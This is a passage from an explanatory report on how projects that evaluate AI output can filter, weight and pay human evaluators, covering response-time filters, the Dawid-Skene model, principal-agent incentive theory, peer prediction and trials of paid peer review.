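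Forced reflection has also failed to reduce bias in medical settings. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of forced reflection failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who were less fond of thinking hard. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of eye doctors, cites a 2014 controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues in which similar strategies did not reduce bias in medical diagnosis.

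### When extra effort can correct a first answer

Most of these results fit the rule that extra effort helps when people have the knowledge and evidence to correct their first answer. The rule explains why a large bonus helped with the trick questions but not with the abstract card problem, and why people judged headlines better when they had time to read and think.

*Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* supports both parts of this explanation. Making people think fast clearly reduced their performance on judgment problems, but the evidence that making them think slowly improved it was equivocal. Incentives for accuracy helped slightly. Separately from these interventions, people who had a simple version of the rule needed to solve a problem tended to do better.

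Shaw and Nave's results fit less well. Many people can solve problems like the bat-and-ball question if they think for longer, and the participants had a reward and feedback, yet wrong AI answers still misled them. Knowledge doesn't help people who find an answer so convincing that they never use what they know. The extra effort has to go into a check that could expose the error, and neither a bonus nor a delay guarantees that people will make such a check.

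The psychiatric experiment is harder to explain. The participants may have lacked the knowledge to do better, or the case details may not have been enough to predict violence, in which case more thought wouldn't have helped. The interruptions may also have failed to make anyone think harder. The reported result fits all three explanations, so it doesn't refute the rule, but it is a reason not to assume that forced reflection will work on a new task.

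The rule can also become circular, because if extra effort fails, someone can always say afterwards that people lacked the necessary knowledge. A fair test has to measure or supply that knowledge separately. A project could take gold items that its evaluators often get wrong and give a random half of the evaluators the relevant source or rule. It could then make a second, independent random assignment, requiring half of the evaluators to spend another minute on each item. If the rule being tested is right, the extra minute should help mainly the evaluators who have the source or already know what it contains.

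Making answers easier to check may also work better than demanding more effort. *AI Watchdog* describes five experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. An evaluator who has to redo a whole problem to test one claim may reasonably decide to trust the AI instead.

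## Should low-effort judgments be discarded or given less weight?

When a project can't get its evaluators to try harder, it can still discard the judgments that look careless or give them less weight. The benefit of either approach depends on how common careless work is and how well an effort signal identifies it.

### Rapid guesses in educational tests

The best-developed filters come from tests with no consequences for the students who take them. Some students click through such tests without reading the questions. In 2005, Wise and Kong introduced a measure of this behaviour called response time effort. The test designer sets a threshold time for each question, below which nobody could read it and work out an answer, and counts any faster answer as a rapid guess. Response time effort is the share of questions on which a student took at least the threshold time, so a student who rushes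 5 of 50 questions scores 0.90.

The response-time threshold should separate guesses from real attempts, not diligent students from less diligent ones. Students who guess blindly among four options are right about 25 per cent of the time, and a test designer can use the answer key to check whether answers below the threshold do any better. An annotation project can run the same check with gold items. If its evaluators answered 100 yes-or-no gold items in under five seconds each and got 52 right, answers that fast are probably little better than guesses. If they got 88 right, a five-second threshold would mostly remove good work.

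The 90-second minimum in the study of tweets about job losses is a similar threshold, but it applies to a batch of 12 tweets. Thresholds for single items need to vary with the item. Venanzi and colleagues analysed data from workers who matched names to web addresses. Workers could match "Switzerland" at a glance to an address ending in the same word, and Indian workers judged it most precisely in 5 to 20 seconds. A 20-second minimum for every item would have removed those judgments. "Southern Avenue" was more ambiguous, and its address ended in a meaningless code, so a worker might have had to open the page.

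Wise and Gao (2017) note in *A general approach to measuring test-taking effort on computer-based tests* that response time effort is meant for questions with fixed options that people must answer before moving on. It suits a simple choice between two AI answers better than a long review, in which an evaluator can write comments and return to earlier parts.

Test designers can also use response times without removing anyone. *An Application of Item Response Time* (2006) introduced the effort-moderated model, which takes response times into account when estimating a student's ability. In ordinary models, abler students are more likely to answer correctly. In the effort-moderated model, this is true only of real attempts, and every student has the same chance of being right on a rapid guess. A rapid guess therefore doesn't affect the estimate of a student's ability, whether it is right or wrong.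 A project could estimate its evaluators' accuracy in the same way, but the estimates would be too high for people who rush mainly through the items they can't judge.

### What removing fast answers changes

Survey researchers have a similar problem with people who rush through questionnaires. In *Exploring the Effects of Removing ‘Too Fast’ Responses and Respondents*, Greszki, Meyer and Schoen (2015) removed fast answers from nine online surveys. The overall distribution of answers did not change. The coefficients in their statistical models moved by about one standard error on average, and rarely by more than two. They conclude that rushing mostly adds random noise, which weakens correlations if it has any effect.

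These results don't mean that the fast answers were good. Suppose 70 per cent of attentive people would answer yes to a question, and 5 per cent of respondents choose yes or no at random. Overall, about 69 per cent of respondents will answer yes, so removing the random answers would change the result by only one point.

Greszki and colleagues also found that the same person's speed varied considerably during a survey. A filter that removes whole respondents therefore discards attentive answers from people who rushed only part of the survey, and keeps rushed answers from people who were slow overall. Removing individual quick answers avoids this problem but still discards some good ones, because, as the survey researcher Zhang points out, not every quick answer is careless.

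The value of a filter depends heavily on how many of the labels are careless. Suppose careless evaluators are right half the time on yes-or-no items, and careful ones are right 90 per cent of the time. Suppose also that a speed filter removes 80 per cent of the careless labels and 5 per cent of the careful ones.

| | 10% of labels careless | 2% of labels careless |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before filtering | 86.0% | 89.2% |
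| Accuracy after filtering | 89.1% | 89.8% |
| Labels discarded | 12.5% | 6.5% |
| Share of discarded labels that were careful | 36% | 75% |
| Share of discarded labels that were correct | 64% | 80% |

Even a perfect filter could not raise accuracy above 90 per cent, because careful evaluators make mistakes too. When only 2 per cent of the labels are careless, removing them can raise accuracy only slightly, and the imperfect filter discards three careful labels for every careless one.

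Collecting more labels could help much more. If three people judged each item in the 2 per cent case and the project took the majority answer, accuracy would rise from 89.2 to 96.8 per cent, provided their errors were independent. That would triple the labelling cost, and the real gain would be smaller because people tend to make mistakes on the same hard items.

### Fast but careful evaluators

The careful labels that the filter discards may well be better than the careful ones it keeps, because specialists are often fast and people answer easy items quickly. The example assumes they are no better. If they were 98 per cent accurate, the filter would raise accuracy in the 2 per cent case by 0.2 points instead of 0.6. The project would also lose a disproportionate share of its labels for easy items. Workers who fear an unfair rejection may also wait before submitting, which makes their recorded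 times less informative.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* had seven annotators compare stories by AI models trained to reason before answering with stories by models without that training. One annotator took a median of only 108 seconds per pair. The study kept this annotator partly because of the steady pace, but also because the person was an English student and professional reader, which could explain the speed.

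The researchers also recalculated the results leaving out one annotator at a time. Removing the fastest annotator changed the share of judgments favouring the reasoning models by 0.2 to 1.9 points, depending on the question. Removing one of the slower annotators changed it by as much as 4.1 points.

The fastest annotator therefore had little influence on the study's conclusions, but this is weak evidence that the person was careful, because removing one annotator is a better test for strong opinions than for carelessness. The seven annotators together preferred the reasoning model's story 55.2 per cent of the time. If one of them had flipped a coin for every pair, removing that person would have changed the figure by only 0.9 points. Removing the annotator who chose the reasoning model 80 per cent of the time changes it by 4.1 points.

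Consistency between each person's answers is better evidence of attention. Annotators chose the better story overall and on five specific qualities, such as empathy. For six of the seven annotators, choices on at least one quality matched their overall choices well beyond chance (the best-matching quality had a Cohen's kappa of 0.47 to 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement). Random clicking would not produce this pattern, although choosing the same story for every question would. Keeping the fast annotator was reasonable, since speed was the only reason for suspicion. But the comparisons had no right answers, so the researchers could not check whether the fast judgments were as good as the slow ones.

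### Filters that remove a point of view

Filtering out annotators can do more harm when the people removed tend to share an opinion. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts to AI models from 0 to 100. They report that removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority view of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

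This filter measures consistency rather than effort. The researchers grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm. For each annotator, they compared how much ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied within random sets of that annotator's ratings. They then split the annotators at the median. To simulate a small project, they repeatedly drew five annotators and recorded whether most of them rated a prompt above 50.

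The figure of 18.6 per cent probably overstates the filter's effect. An appendix reports that, compared with sampling all the annotators, sampling only the more consistent half changed the majority view for 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts, or about 11 per cent. Sampling only the less consistent half changed it for 11. The two counts together come to almost 19 per cent of the prompts, so the 18.6 per cent seems to include changes caused by removing the consistent annotators.

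Even an 11 per cent change is substantial, and this one was systematic. The more consistent annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, so a model trained only on their labels would probably be more cautious. That would be an improvement if the other annotators were careless. But people can also look inconsistent because they pay attention to the details of each prompt. Someone who gives 5 to a question about protecting their own privacy and 95 to a request for a stranger's home address has good reasons for both ratings, but the difference counts as inconsistency on this measure.

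Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistency even among people who passed attention checks. Demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of it, so the filter for inconsistency did not simply remove one social group. It may still have removed people who sincerely hold a more permissive view of harm. The researchers did not test whether filtering improves a reward model.

Inconsistent ratings of the same item by the same person are a better reason to doubt a label. In a second dataset, PRISM, one person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a friendly greeting on three occasions and rated it 10, 50 and 100. It is hard to see how a stable preference could explain that spread. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. If five people each rate 2,000 items at $0.50 per rating, repeating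 5 per cent would add $250 to a budget of $5,000.

### How much each vote should count

Discarding a judgment gives it a weight of zero. A project that collects several judgments per item can instead give each one a weight that depends on the evaluator's accuracy. Suppose the possible answers are yes and no, both are equally likely at the outset, and evaluators make independent errors. The best weight for someone who is right with probability p is

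ln(p / (1 − p))

This is because each vote multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by p / (1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the project can add up the weights on each side and choose the answer with the higher total.

| Evaluator's accuracy | Effect of one vote on the odds | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | × 1 | 0 |
| 60% | × 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 80% | × 4 | 1.39 |
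| 84% | × 5.25 | 1.66 |
| 90% | × 9 | 2.20 |

Guesses get a weight of zero, so filtering out rapid guesses is a special case of this rule. When evaluators differ greatly in accuracy, the weighted vote can reverse the majority. If one evaluator with 90 per cent accuracy approves an AI answer and two with 60 per cent accuracy reject it, the weights favour approval by 2.20 to 0.81, and the answer has an 80 per cent chance of being right. The less accurate evaluators would need six votes to outvote the more accurate one.

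Effort signals rarely distinguish accurate evaluators from inaccurate ones this well. Suppose evaluators who take longer than usual are right 84 per cent of the time and the others 80 per cent. Their weights are 1.66 and 1.39, so two faster evaluators outvote a slower one. With an odd number of evaluators, these weights could overturn a majority only if at least 13 people judged the item. With an even number, they would mainly break ties. Few projects collect that many judgments per item, so weighting by effort would make little difference to most of them.

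Giving slower judgments more weight would make the results slightly worse in tasks where slower judgments are less accurate. A project should therefore check how time relates to accuracy on its own gold items before weighting by time. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but two evaluators who both favour longer answers will often make the same mistake, and adding their weights counts the same evidence twice.

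Giving more weight to slow choices in preference data would give slow readers more influence over what the model learns. Discarding fast choices could also remove the labels that methods such as ResponseRank rely on most.

### Estimating accuracy from gold items and agreement

Calculating these weights requires knowing how accurate each evaluator is, which gold items measure directly. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018) describes how crowdsourcing platforms use gold items in an entry quiz and then hide more among the real tasks. The platforms typically discard all the answers of a worker who does badly and have other workers redo the tasks, which takes more time and money.

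Ten gold items would identify careless evaluators better than the speed filter in the earlier example. If the gold items are as hard as the rest of the work, removing everyone who gets six or fewer right would exclude 83 per cent of the careless evaluators and about 1 per cent of the careful ones. But gold items are poor at detecting small differences, and it would take several hundred to distinguish an evaluator with 84 per cent accuracy from one with 80 per cent.

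A project with few gold items can estimate accuracy from how often evaluators agree. Suppose people make independent errors on yes-or-no items, and each person is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no. For two people with accuracies p and q,

2 × (share of items on which they agree) − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Three evaluators are enough to solve for everyone's accuracy. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 74 per cent of items, Ana and Carl on 58 per cent, and Ben and Carl on 56 per cent. The left-hand side is then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12 for the three pairs. Multiplying the two values that involve Ana and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64. The square root is 0.8, so Ana is right 90 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives 80 per cent for Ben and 60 per cent for Carl.

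The calculation needs no answer key, but it assumes that the evaluators do better than chance. Three evaluators who were right 10, 20 and 40 per cent of the time would agree with each other exactly as often as three who were right 90, 80 and 60 per cent.

The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, applies the same idea to many evaluators at once. It doesn't assume that people are equally accurate on every kind of item. Instead, it estimates how often each evaluator gives each response for each possible right answer. The calculation can start from the majority answers and then repeats two steps:

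1. Compare each evaluator's responses with the current best guesses at the right answers, and estimate that evaluator's error rates.
2. Use everyone's error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer to each item.

The procedure stops when the estimates no longer change. Separate error rates matter when an evaluator is too lenient. Suppose an evaluator approves 95 per cent of working programs but also 60 per cent of broken ones. If 80 per cent of the programs work, the evaluator is right 84 per cent of the time. A weight based on this overall accuracy would multiply the odds in favour of either verdict by 5.25. With separate error rates, an approval multiplies the odds that the program works by only 1.6 (0.95 / 0.60), while a rejection multiplies the odds that it is broken by 8 (0.40 / 0.05). Measuring how long the evaluator worked would not reveal this difference.

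However, if most evaluators share a bias, the model can rate the biased evaluators as accurate. Jin and colleagues say its main weakness is that its estimates are unreliable for people who have given few responses. Venanzi and colleagues describe a dataset of tweets with five possible labels, in which 30 per cent of the workers judged only 15 tweets each. The model would have to estimate 20 separate rates for each of those workers.

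### When effort adds information

Venanzi and colleagues tested whether using completion times as well as agreement between workers is better than using agreement alone. They assumed that people who make a genuine attempt at an item finish within a range of times specific to that item. Their model estimates this range together with the right answer, each worker's error rates, and how often each worker makes a genuine attempt. It leaves out judgments that don't seem to be genuine attempts.

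The table shows how well three versions of the model separated correct matches between names and web addresses from incorrect ones. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random correct match above a random incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| What the model estimates | US workers | Indian workers |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates | 0.642 | 0.541 |
| Error rates and genuine attempts | 0.774 | 0.618 |
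| Error rates, genuine attempts and time ranges | 0.780 | 0.693 |

Time improved the results considerably for the Indian workers but hardly at all for the US workers. According to the full model, 60 per cent of the Indian workers usually made genuine attempts, compared with 93 per cent of US workers. This fits the filtering example, in which removing careless labels helps most when there are many of them. But the Indian group had only 25 workers, so a few people could account for much of the gain.

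The researchers also tested the model on 300 tweets about the weather. Its average recall was 0.730 when it used time and 0.703 when it didn't, while using the share of votes for each label scored 0.728. These differences are too small to mean much. Average recall weights all five labels equally, and one label applied to only five tweets, so one of those tweets could change the score by 0.04.

Because this model also had to estimate a time range for every item, it had no clear advantage on smaller samples, where effort signals should be most useful. Jin and colleagues describe a simpler approach that adjusts each worker's estimated ability using features such as response time, device and the order of responses. It learns one set of adjustments from all the workers, so it can apply them to someone who has labelled only a few items.

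Direct evidence of a new evaluator's accuracy can quickly outweigh a sign of low effort. Suppose 10 per cent of evaluators are careless, and that 80 per cent of careless evaluators and 5 per cent of careful ones work unusually fast. A fast newcomer then has a 64 per cent chance of being careless. If careless evaluators get half of the gold items right and careful ones 90 per cent, that chance falls to 23 per cent after three correct answers in a row and to about 0.5 per cent after ten. Giving fast newcomers extra gold items would therefore be much fairer than rejecting them for their speed, and would take little extra work.

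Effort signals can also reveal changes during a session before gold items do. If 5 per cent of items are gold and an evaluator judges 60 items an hour, the project gets three gold results an hour. Someone who stops reading after two good hours will keep a high average score on gold items for a while, but their time per item may drop within minutes. Some versions of the Dawid–Skene model allow error rates to change over time, but they need enough new judgments to detect the change.

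A faster pace may mean only that the evaluator has learned the task, as it probably did for the crowd workers who checked the truth of statements. When an evaluator suddenly speeds up, a project could send them more gold items and ask a second person to judge a sample of their recent work. It could then discard the fast labels only if these checks find more errors than before.

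## Should evaluators be paid for effort?

Filters and weights deal with careless judgments after a buyer has paid for them. The buyer can also change what it pays for. The buyer wants accurate judgments, but the evaluator has to put in the effort to make them. If a label earns 20 cents whether it is right or wrong, a minute of careful reading earns the evaluator nothing extra. The buyer can't simply pay for care or accuracy instead, because it can't fully observe either.

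Economists call this moral hazard and study it with principal-agent models, in which a principal hires an agent whose effort the principal cannot observe.

### The case for using every signal

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked when pay should depend on more than the result of the work. In the model, the result depends on effort and luck, and the agent dislikes risk. Paying by results encourages effort but also lowers the agent's pay when luck is bad. Another signal can help separate effort from luck. In one example, a repairer earns more the longer a machine keeps running, but the machine can also fail because of a part outside the repairer's control. If both sides can see which part failed, the best contract pays the repairer more when that part caused the failure.

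Holmstrom proved that a signal is valuable "if and only if it is informative", meaning that it provides information about effort that the result doesn't. Even a very noisy signal qualifies. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) extends this result, now known as the informativeness principle, to cases that the original mathematics did not cover.

Time on task can easily pass this test. In the earlier filtering example, careful evaluators are right 90 per cent of the time and careless ones 50 per cent. Suppose that 5 per cent of careful judgments and 80 per cent of careless ones are fast, whether or not they are right. A careless evaluator is then about nine times as likely as a careful one to give a fast correct answer, and a careful evaluator is about nine times as likely as a careless one to give a slower correct answer. By Holmstrom's reasoning, the buyer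 should pay more for the slower correct answer, even though both labels are equally good.

That conclusion would be unfair to a fast specialist, and it relies on assumptions that rarely hold in annotation. The proof assumes the signal is free to collect and use, and shows only that it has some value, which may be tiny. The agent in the model also chooses only how hard to work, whereas a real evaluator can appear to work longer by waiting before clicking "submit". Some economists have since argued that if agents can precisely control every measure, a signal is worth paying for only when it improves the estimate of the outcome the buyer wants, which in an evaluation project is accuracy.

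### The parts of the job that nobody measures

An employer may do best not to base pay on a measure, even a good one. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) give the example of paying teachers by their students' test scores. Teachers might work harder on the basic skills in the test but spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. Factory workers paid by the piece may similarly produce more at the expense of quality.

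In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides attention between a task the employer can measure and one it can't, and the burden on the worker depends only on the total. Any reward for the measured task therefore leads the worker to neglect the other one completely. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract is a fixed wage, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. This result assumes that workers don't mind working up to a point and will divide that effort as the employer asks. Someone who dislikes every minute of annotation would do nothing for a fixed wage.

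A project can count the comments a reviewer makes on AI-written code, but often can't tell whether the reviewer missed a serious flaw. Paying per comment would encourage many trivial ones, and paying for longer comments would encourage padding.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. A project could pay one group bonuses for short factual checks that include gold items, and another a fixed wage for open-ended reviews.

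### Hourly pay, pay per item and gold bonuses

Suppose a careful judgment takes 60 seconds and is right 90 per cent of the time, while a guess takes 5 seconds and is right half the time. The table shows what an evaluator would earn on average if there were no limit on the number of items.

| Scheme | An hour of careful work | An hour of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| $12 per hour | $12 | $12 |
| $0.20 per item | $12 | $144 |
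| $5 per correct gold item, with 10% of items gold | $27 | $180 |

Pay per item rewards speed, especially careless speed. Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush but gives evaluators no financial reason to be careful. The gold bonus rewards accuracy, but in this example guessing still pays far better because the guesser completes 720 items an hour.

A gold bonus works better if each evaluator has a fixed number of items. Suppose a share g of the items is gold and the evaluator can't tell which. Effort costs the evaluator c per item and raises the chance of a correct answer from q to p. A bonus of B for each correct gold item makes the effort worthwhile on average if

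gB(p − q) ≥ c

If a tenth of the items are gold and effort costs the evaluator 20 cents per item, the bonus B for each correct answer on a gold item must be large enough to cover that cost. When effort raises accuracy from 50 to 90 per cent, B must be at least $5. When effort raises accuracy only from 86 to 90 per cent, B must be at least $50. With a $50 bonus, the evaluator would earn an average of $4.30 per item without the effort and $4.50 with it, so the buyer would pay $4.50 per item to obtain effort that costs 20 cents.

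Adding gold items doesn't reduce this expense. If half the items were gold, the $5 bonus could fall to $1, but evaluators would collect it five times as often, so the average cost would stay at 45 cents per item. But each evaluator's income would depend less on luck.

When p equals q, no bonus is large enough to motivate effort. This may be why even a $130 bonus did little for students who didn't know how to approach a problem. Bonuses also fail if evaluators can recognise the gold items, because they can then save their effort for those. If the gold items are easier than the rest, a bonus may motivate only enough attention to get the easy ones right.

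### Paying for agreement

A project without gold items can pay evaluators for agreeing with one another, but the simplest version discourages expertise. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, imagines someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph. If pay depends on matching another person's label, the expert does better by writing just "lynx". Evaluators could also match perfectly if they all approved everything.

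Peer prediction schemes try to pay only for informative agreement. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) presents one for yes-or-no judgments. An evaluator gets one point for agreeing with a randomly chosen partner on an item, minus the agreement expected by chance. The project estimates chance agreement from how often each evaluator says yes on other items.

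If two careful evaluators are each independently right 90 per cent of the time, and half the items deserve a yes, they agree on 82 per cent of items, because both are right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent. Chance agreement is 50 per cent, so each earns 0.32 points per item on average. Two people who always say yes agree every time, but their chance agreement is also 100 per cent, so they earn nothing. Random guessing also earns nothing on average. At 62.5 cents per point, the reward for careful work would just cover the 20-cent cost of effort in the earlier example.

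The scheme becomes harder to use when nearly all the items have the same answer. If 95 per cent of an AI model's answers are right, the same careful evaluators earn only 0.06 points per item, so each point must be worth about $3.30 to cover their effort.

Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that if everyone else works carefully and reports honestly, each evaluator does best to do the same, and that no other stable pattern of behaviour pays more. But the proof assumes that evaluators don't collude, and that someone who makes no effort learns nothing about the item. The second assumption fits AI output poorly, because anyone can see at a glance which of two answers is longer. If two evaluators always choose the longer answer, and it appears on the left half the time, they agree on every item, whereas chance alone would make them agree on 50 per cent. With a few seconds' work, they earn 0.5 points per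 item, which is more than the careful pair earns.

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a payment scheme for preference labels in which each person needs to judge only one pair of answers. The scheme assumes that preferences are consistent across pairs, so that if people tend to prefer A to B, a third answer should beat B more often than it beats A. Under that assumption, honest reporting pays more than any other stable pattern in which everyone uses the same strategy.

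Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes for rewarding honest answers that nobody can verify, and found the evidence for them "sparse and weak". In a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, Mechanical Turk workers who repeatedly played a simple peer-prediction game soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better than the truth. Workers on fixed pay were more honest. But the workers already had the information they were supposed to report, so the experiment didn't test whether the scheme could motivate people to put effort into getting it.

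Scoring people against a group they respect has worked better. In a 2021 study that Lehmann describes, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to make forecasts. Some learned that they would earn most by predicting what a separate group of superforecasters had said. Forecasters given this incentive were significantly more accurate than people without it, and about as accurate as people scored against real outcomes. They also spent as much time and consulted as many sources as those scored on outcomes.

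Telling people that honesty pays best, without explaining how, also tends to make their reports more accurate. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and warns that the claim may be false, since the answer that pays most can depend on what other people say.

Lehmann recommends paying for accuracy directly whenever the truth is available, even if the project can check only some of the answers. Evaluators then do best by being accurate, whatever other people do. Dasgupta and Ghosh object that random checks waste too much effort at the scale needed to motivate people. The bonus condition partly supports Lehmann, because a larger bonus can make up for fewer gold items. But when gold items are very scarce, pay depends heavily on luck, and evaluators who dislike risk may not want the job.

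### Bonuses for crowd workers and annotators

Higher pay does not necessarily lead to better work. Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, found that higher pay led Mechanical Turk workers to do more tasks but not to do them better. The better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so they may have felt no better rewarded. But Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that bonuses for good work improved quality in tasks such as proofreading, where people who spend longer can find more errors. This fits the bonus condition, since a bonus can work only if effort makes a real difference to the result.

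The form of the bonus matters too. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues modelled a company that checks a sample of each annotator's preference labels. It could pay in proportion to the share that pass, or pay a fixed bonus to anyone above a pass mark. In both cases the company does worse than if it could see the quality of the work directly. If it checks n labels, this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n under proportional pay and 1/√(n log n) under the pass mark. Going from 100 checks to 400 would therefore cut the gap to roughly a quarter of its size under proportional pay, but only to about 44 per cent under the pass mark.

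Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that the pass mark is less efficient because, as the test becomes more reliable, annotators can reduce their effort to just above the level they need to pass.

For example, suppose an evaluator judges 100 items, ten of them gold, and careful work costs them 20 cents per item. With a $25 bonus for getting at least seven gold items right, full effort earns an average of $4.68 after the cost of effort, slightly more than the $4.30 from guessing. But working carefully on only 70 items and guessing the rest earns an average of about $7. Raising the pass mark to nine and the bonus to $28 would make full effort the best choice, but 26 per cent of fully careful evaluators would miss the bonus through bad luck.

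*How Humans Help LLMs* also proposes basing pay on how consistently annotators label repeated items. That check may work less well once pay depends on it, because annotators can look consistent by always choosing the longer answer.

Liu, Cai and colleagues ran an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. Each person chose the safer of two AI answers nine times. Two of the nine choices were gold items, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base pay. For half of the annotators, the gold items looked like all the others. For the other half, the same gold items included an instruction to choose a particular answer.

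| Type of gold item | Accuracy on the other items if both gold items were right | Accuracy if at least one was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking items separated the two groups slightly better. With seven other questions per person, the gaps amount to about 0.8 and 0.5 of a question. The experiment doesn't show that a bonus improves accuracy, because everyone could earn one.

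The researchers chose as gold items the comparisons about which an existing reward model was most certain. This takes little work and finds clear cases, but it selects for easy ones. Annotators could also be paid for repeating the reward model's mistakes, unless experts check the answers first, as the researchers suggest.

### Trials of paid peer review

The medical journal *Critical Care Medicine* ran the main trial of paid peer review. For about six months from September 2023, it alternated every two weeks between offering invited reviewers $250 and offering them no payment. The journal invited 715 people, according to Slashdot's *Publishers Trial Paying Peer Reviewers*, which summarises a report in *Nature*. CSPaper's *Would You Review More Papers for $250?* gives the main results.

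| | $250 offered | No payment |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the invitation | 52.7% | 47.8% |
| Completed the review | 49.8% | 42.2% |

Paid reviews also arrived about a day sooner. NeuroDojo's *A test of pay for peer review* (2025) interprets the acceptance figures as showing no difference, which is reasonable because a five-point gap in a trial of this size could easily be chance. The increase in completed reviews is stronger evidence that payment helped. Among reviewers who accepted, about 94 per cent of the paid group finished, compared with 88 per cent of the unpaid group.

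Each additional review would cost the journal about $1,640, because for every 100 invitations it would pay for about 50 reviews but gain fewer than eight that it would not otherwise have received.

*Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (2025) found that payment had no visible effect on quality, based on editors' assessments of 205 of the 333 reports. The journal paid reviewers for completing a review, whatever its quality, so there was little reason to expect an improvement. Editors' ratings could also have missed an improvement, as they largely did in the *BMJ* training trial.

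Other journals have seen larger effects on speed. At an economics journal, a $100 gift card reduced the median review time by eight days. *Biology Open* pays £220 per manuscript if the review is on time and an editor considers it adequate. JournalMetrics (2026) reports that authors waited an average of 5.5 working days for a first decision under this system, compared with 37.7 under conventional review. Reviewers accepted 67 per cent of invitations, compared with 23 per cent under the conventional system. The journal was comparing two review systems, so money may not account for the whole difference.

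Academica's *Compensating peer reviewers may speed up publishing process* mentions concerns that payment could raise subscription costs or encourage reviewers to put quantity before quality. There was no sign of worse reviews in the *Critical Care Medicine* trial, but it was too short to show whether people would come to treat reviewing as a source of income. For a project that checks AI output, these trials are better evidence that payment can recruit evaluators quickly than that it makes them more accurate.

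### Paying by the hour

The strongest argument for hourly pay is fairness. Under pay per item, an evaluator given long or difficult items earns less for the same amount of work. At a dollar per pair, the fastest annotator in the story comparison study would have earned about $33 an hour and the slowest less than $9, though there was no evidence that the fastest judgments were the best. Bonuses can be unfair too. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) warns that schemes that reward effort may disadvantage people who have limited time or resources or are new to a task.

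Hourly pay also lets an evaluator open a source, run the code or reread a difficult passage without losing money, as they would under pay per item. This matters most when a project can't measure the quality of such checks, which is when Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend a fixed wage. However, none of these experiments compared the two kinds of pay, so the claim that hourly pay produces more careful work rests on theory.

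The main objection to hourly pay is that evaluators who make little effort earn as much as those who concentrate. Slow evaluators also earn more per judgment than equally accurate fast ones, and evaluators can overstate their hours. A quick, accurate specialist may leave unless the hourly rate reflects that skill.

A project can deal with some of these problems without paying for each minute or word. It could set hourly rates by tested skill and use results on gold items to decide who gets more work. The prospect of future work is itself an incentive, but nobody should lose the job over a single bad result, for the same reason that a strict pass mark is unfair to careful people. Small bonuses for accuracy make sense in tasks where effort clearly improves the answer, as long as they don't distract evaluators from something more important.

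Project managers who are unsure whether to pay by the hour or per item could randomly assign evaluators to each, with rates set so that a typical careful worker earns the same either way. They could compare the groups' accuracy on hidden gold items that don't affect anyone's pay, and decide whether a difference in accuracy is worth any extra time.

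## How can effort signals be faked, and which ones hold up?

Rewarding an effort signal gives people a reason to produce the signal without the effort. The signal stays informative only if it is harder for a careless evaluator to produce than for a careful one. The reward must also be large enough to make the signal worth producing for a careful evaluator, but too small to make it worthwhile for a careless one.

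A minimum time per item can easily fail this condition. In the earlier pay example, an evaluator who guessed every five seconds at 20 cents an item earned $144 an hour, while a careful one earned $12. Suppose the project rejects any judgment made in under 60 seconds. The careful evaluator already takes that long, so their pay doesn't change. A guesser who waits out each minute now earns only $12 an hour, but one who opens ten items at once and answers them when the minute is up earns $120. Even if people can open only one item at a time, they can wait out the minute without reading it.

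Most other signals are also cheap to fake.

| Signal | Cost to a careful evaluator | Cost to a careless evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Time on task | None, if the minimum is realistic | Waiting, often while doing other work |
| Length of a review or rationale | Minutes of writing | Seconds with an AI model |
| Revisions | A few clicks, if the first answer was right | A few clicks |
| Records of mouse movements, scrolling and typing | Some privacy | Tedious by hand, but possibly little with software |
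| Details in a rationale that show knowledge of the item | A little extra writing | Reading the item, or giving it to an AI model |
| Right answers on hidden gold items | None | Usually the work of getting them right |

Written explanations now take less effort to fake than to write honestly. Someone who hasn't read the item can generate a fluent rationale almost instantly, while someone who writes their own may spend longer on it than on the judgment. Rewarding length would therefore mostly burden the people who do the work themselves.

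### When careless evaluators learn the check

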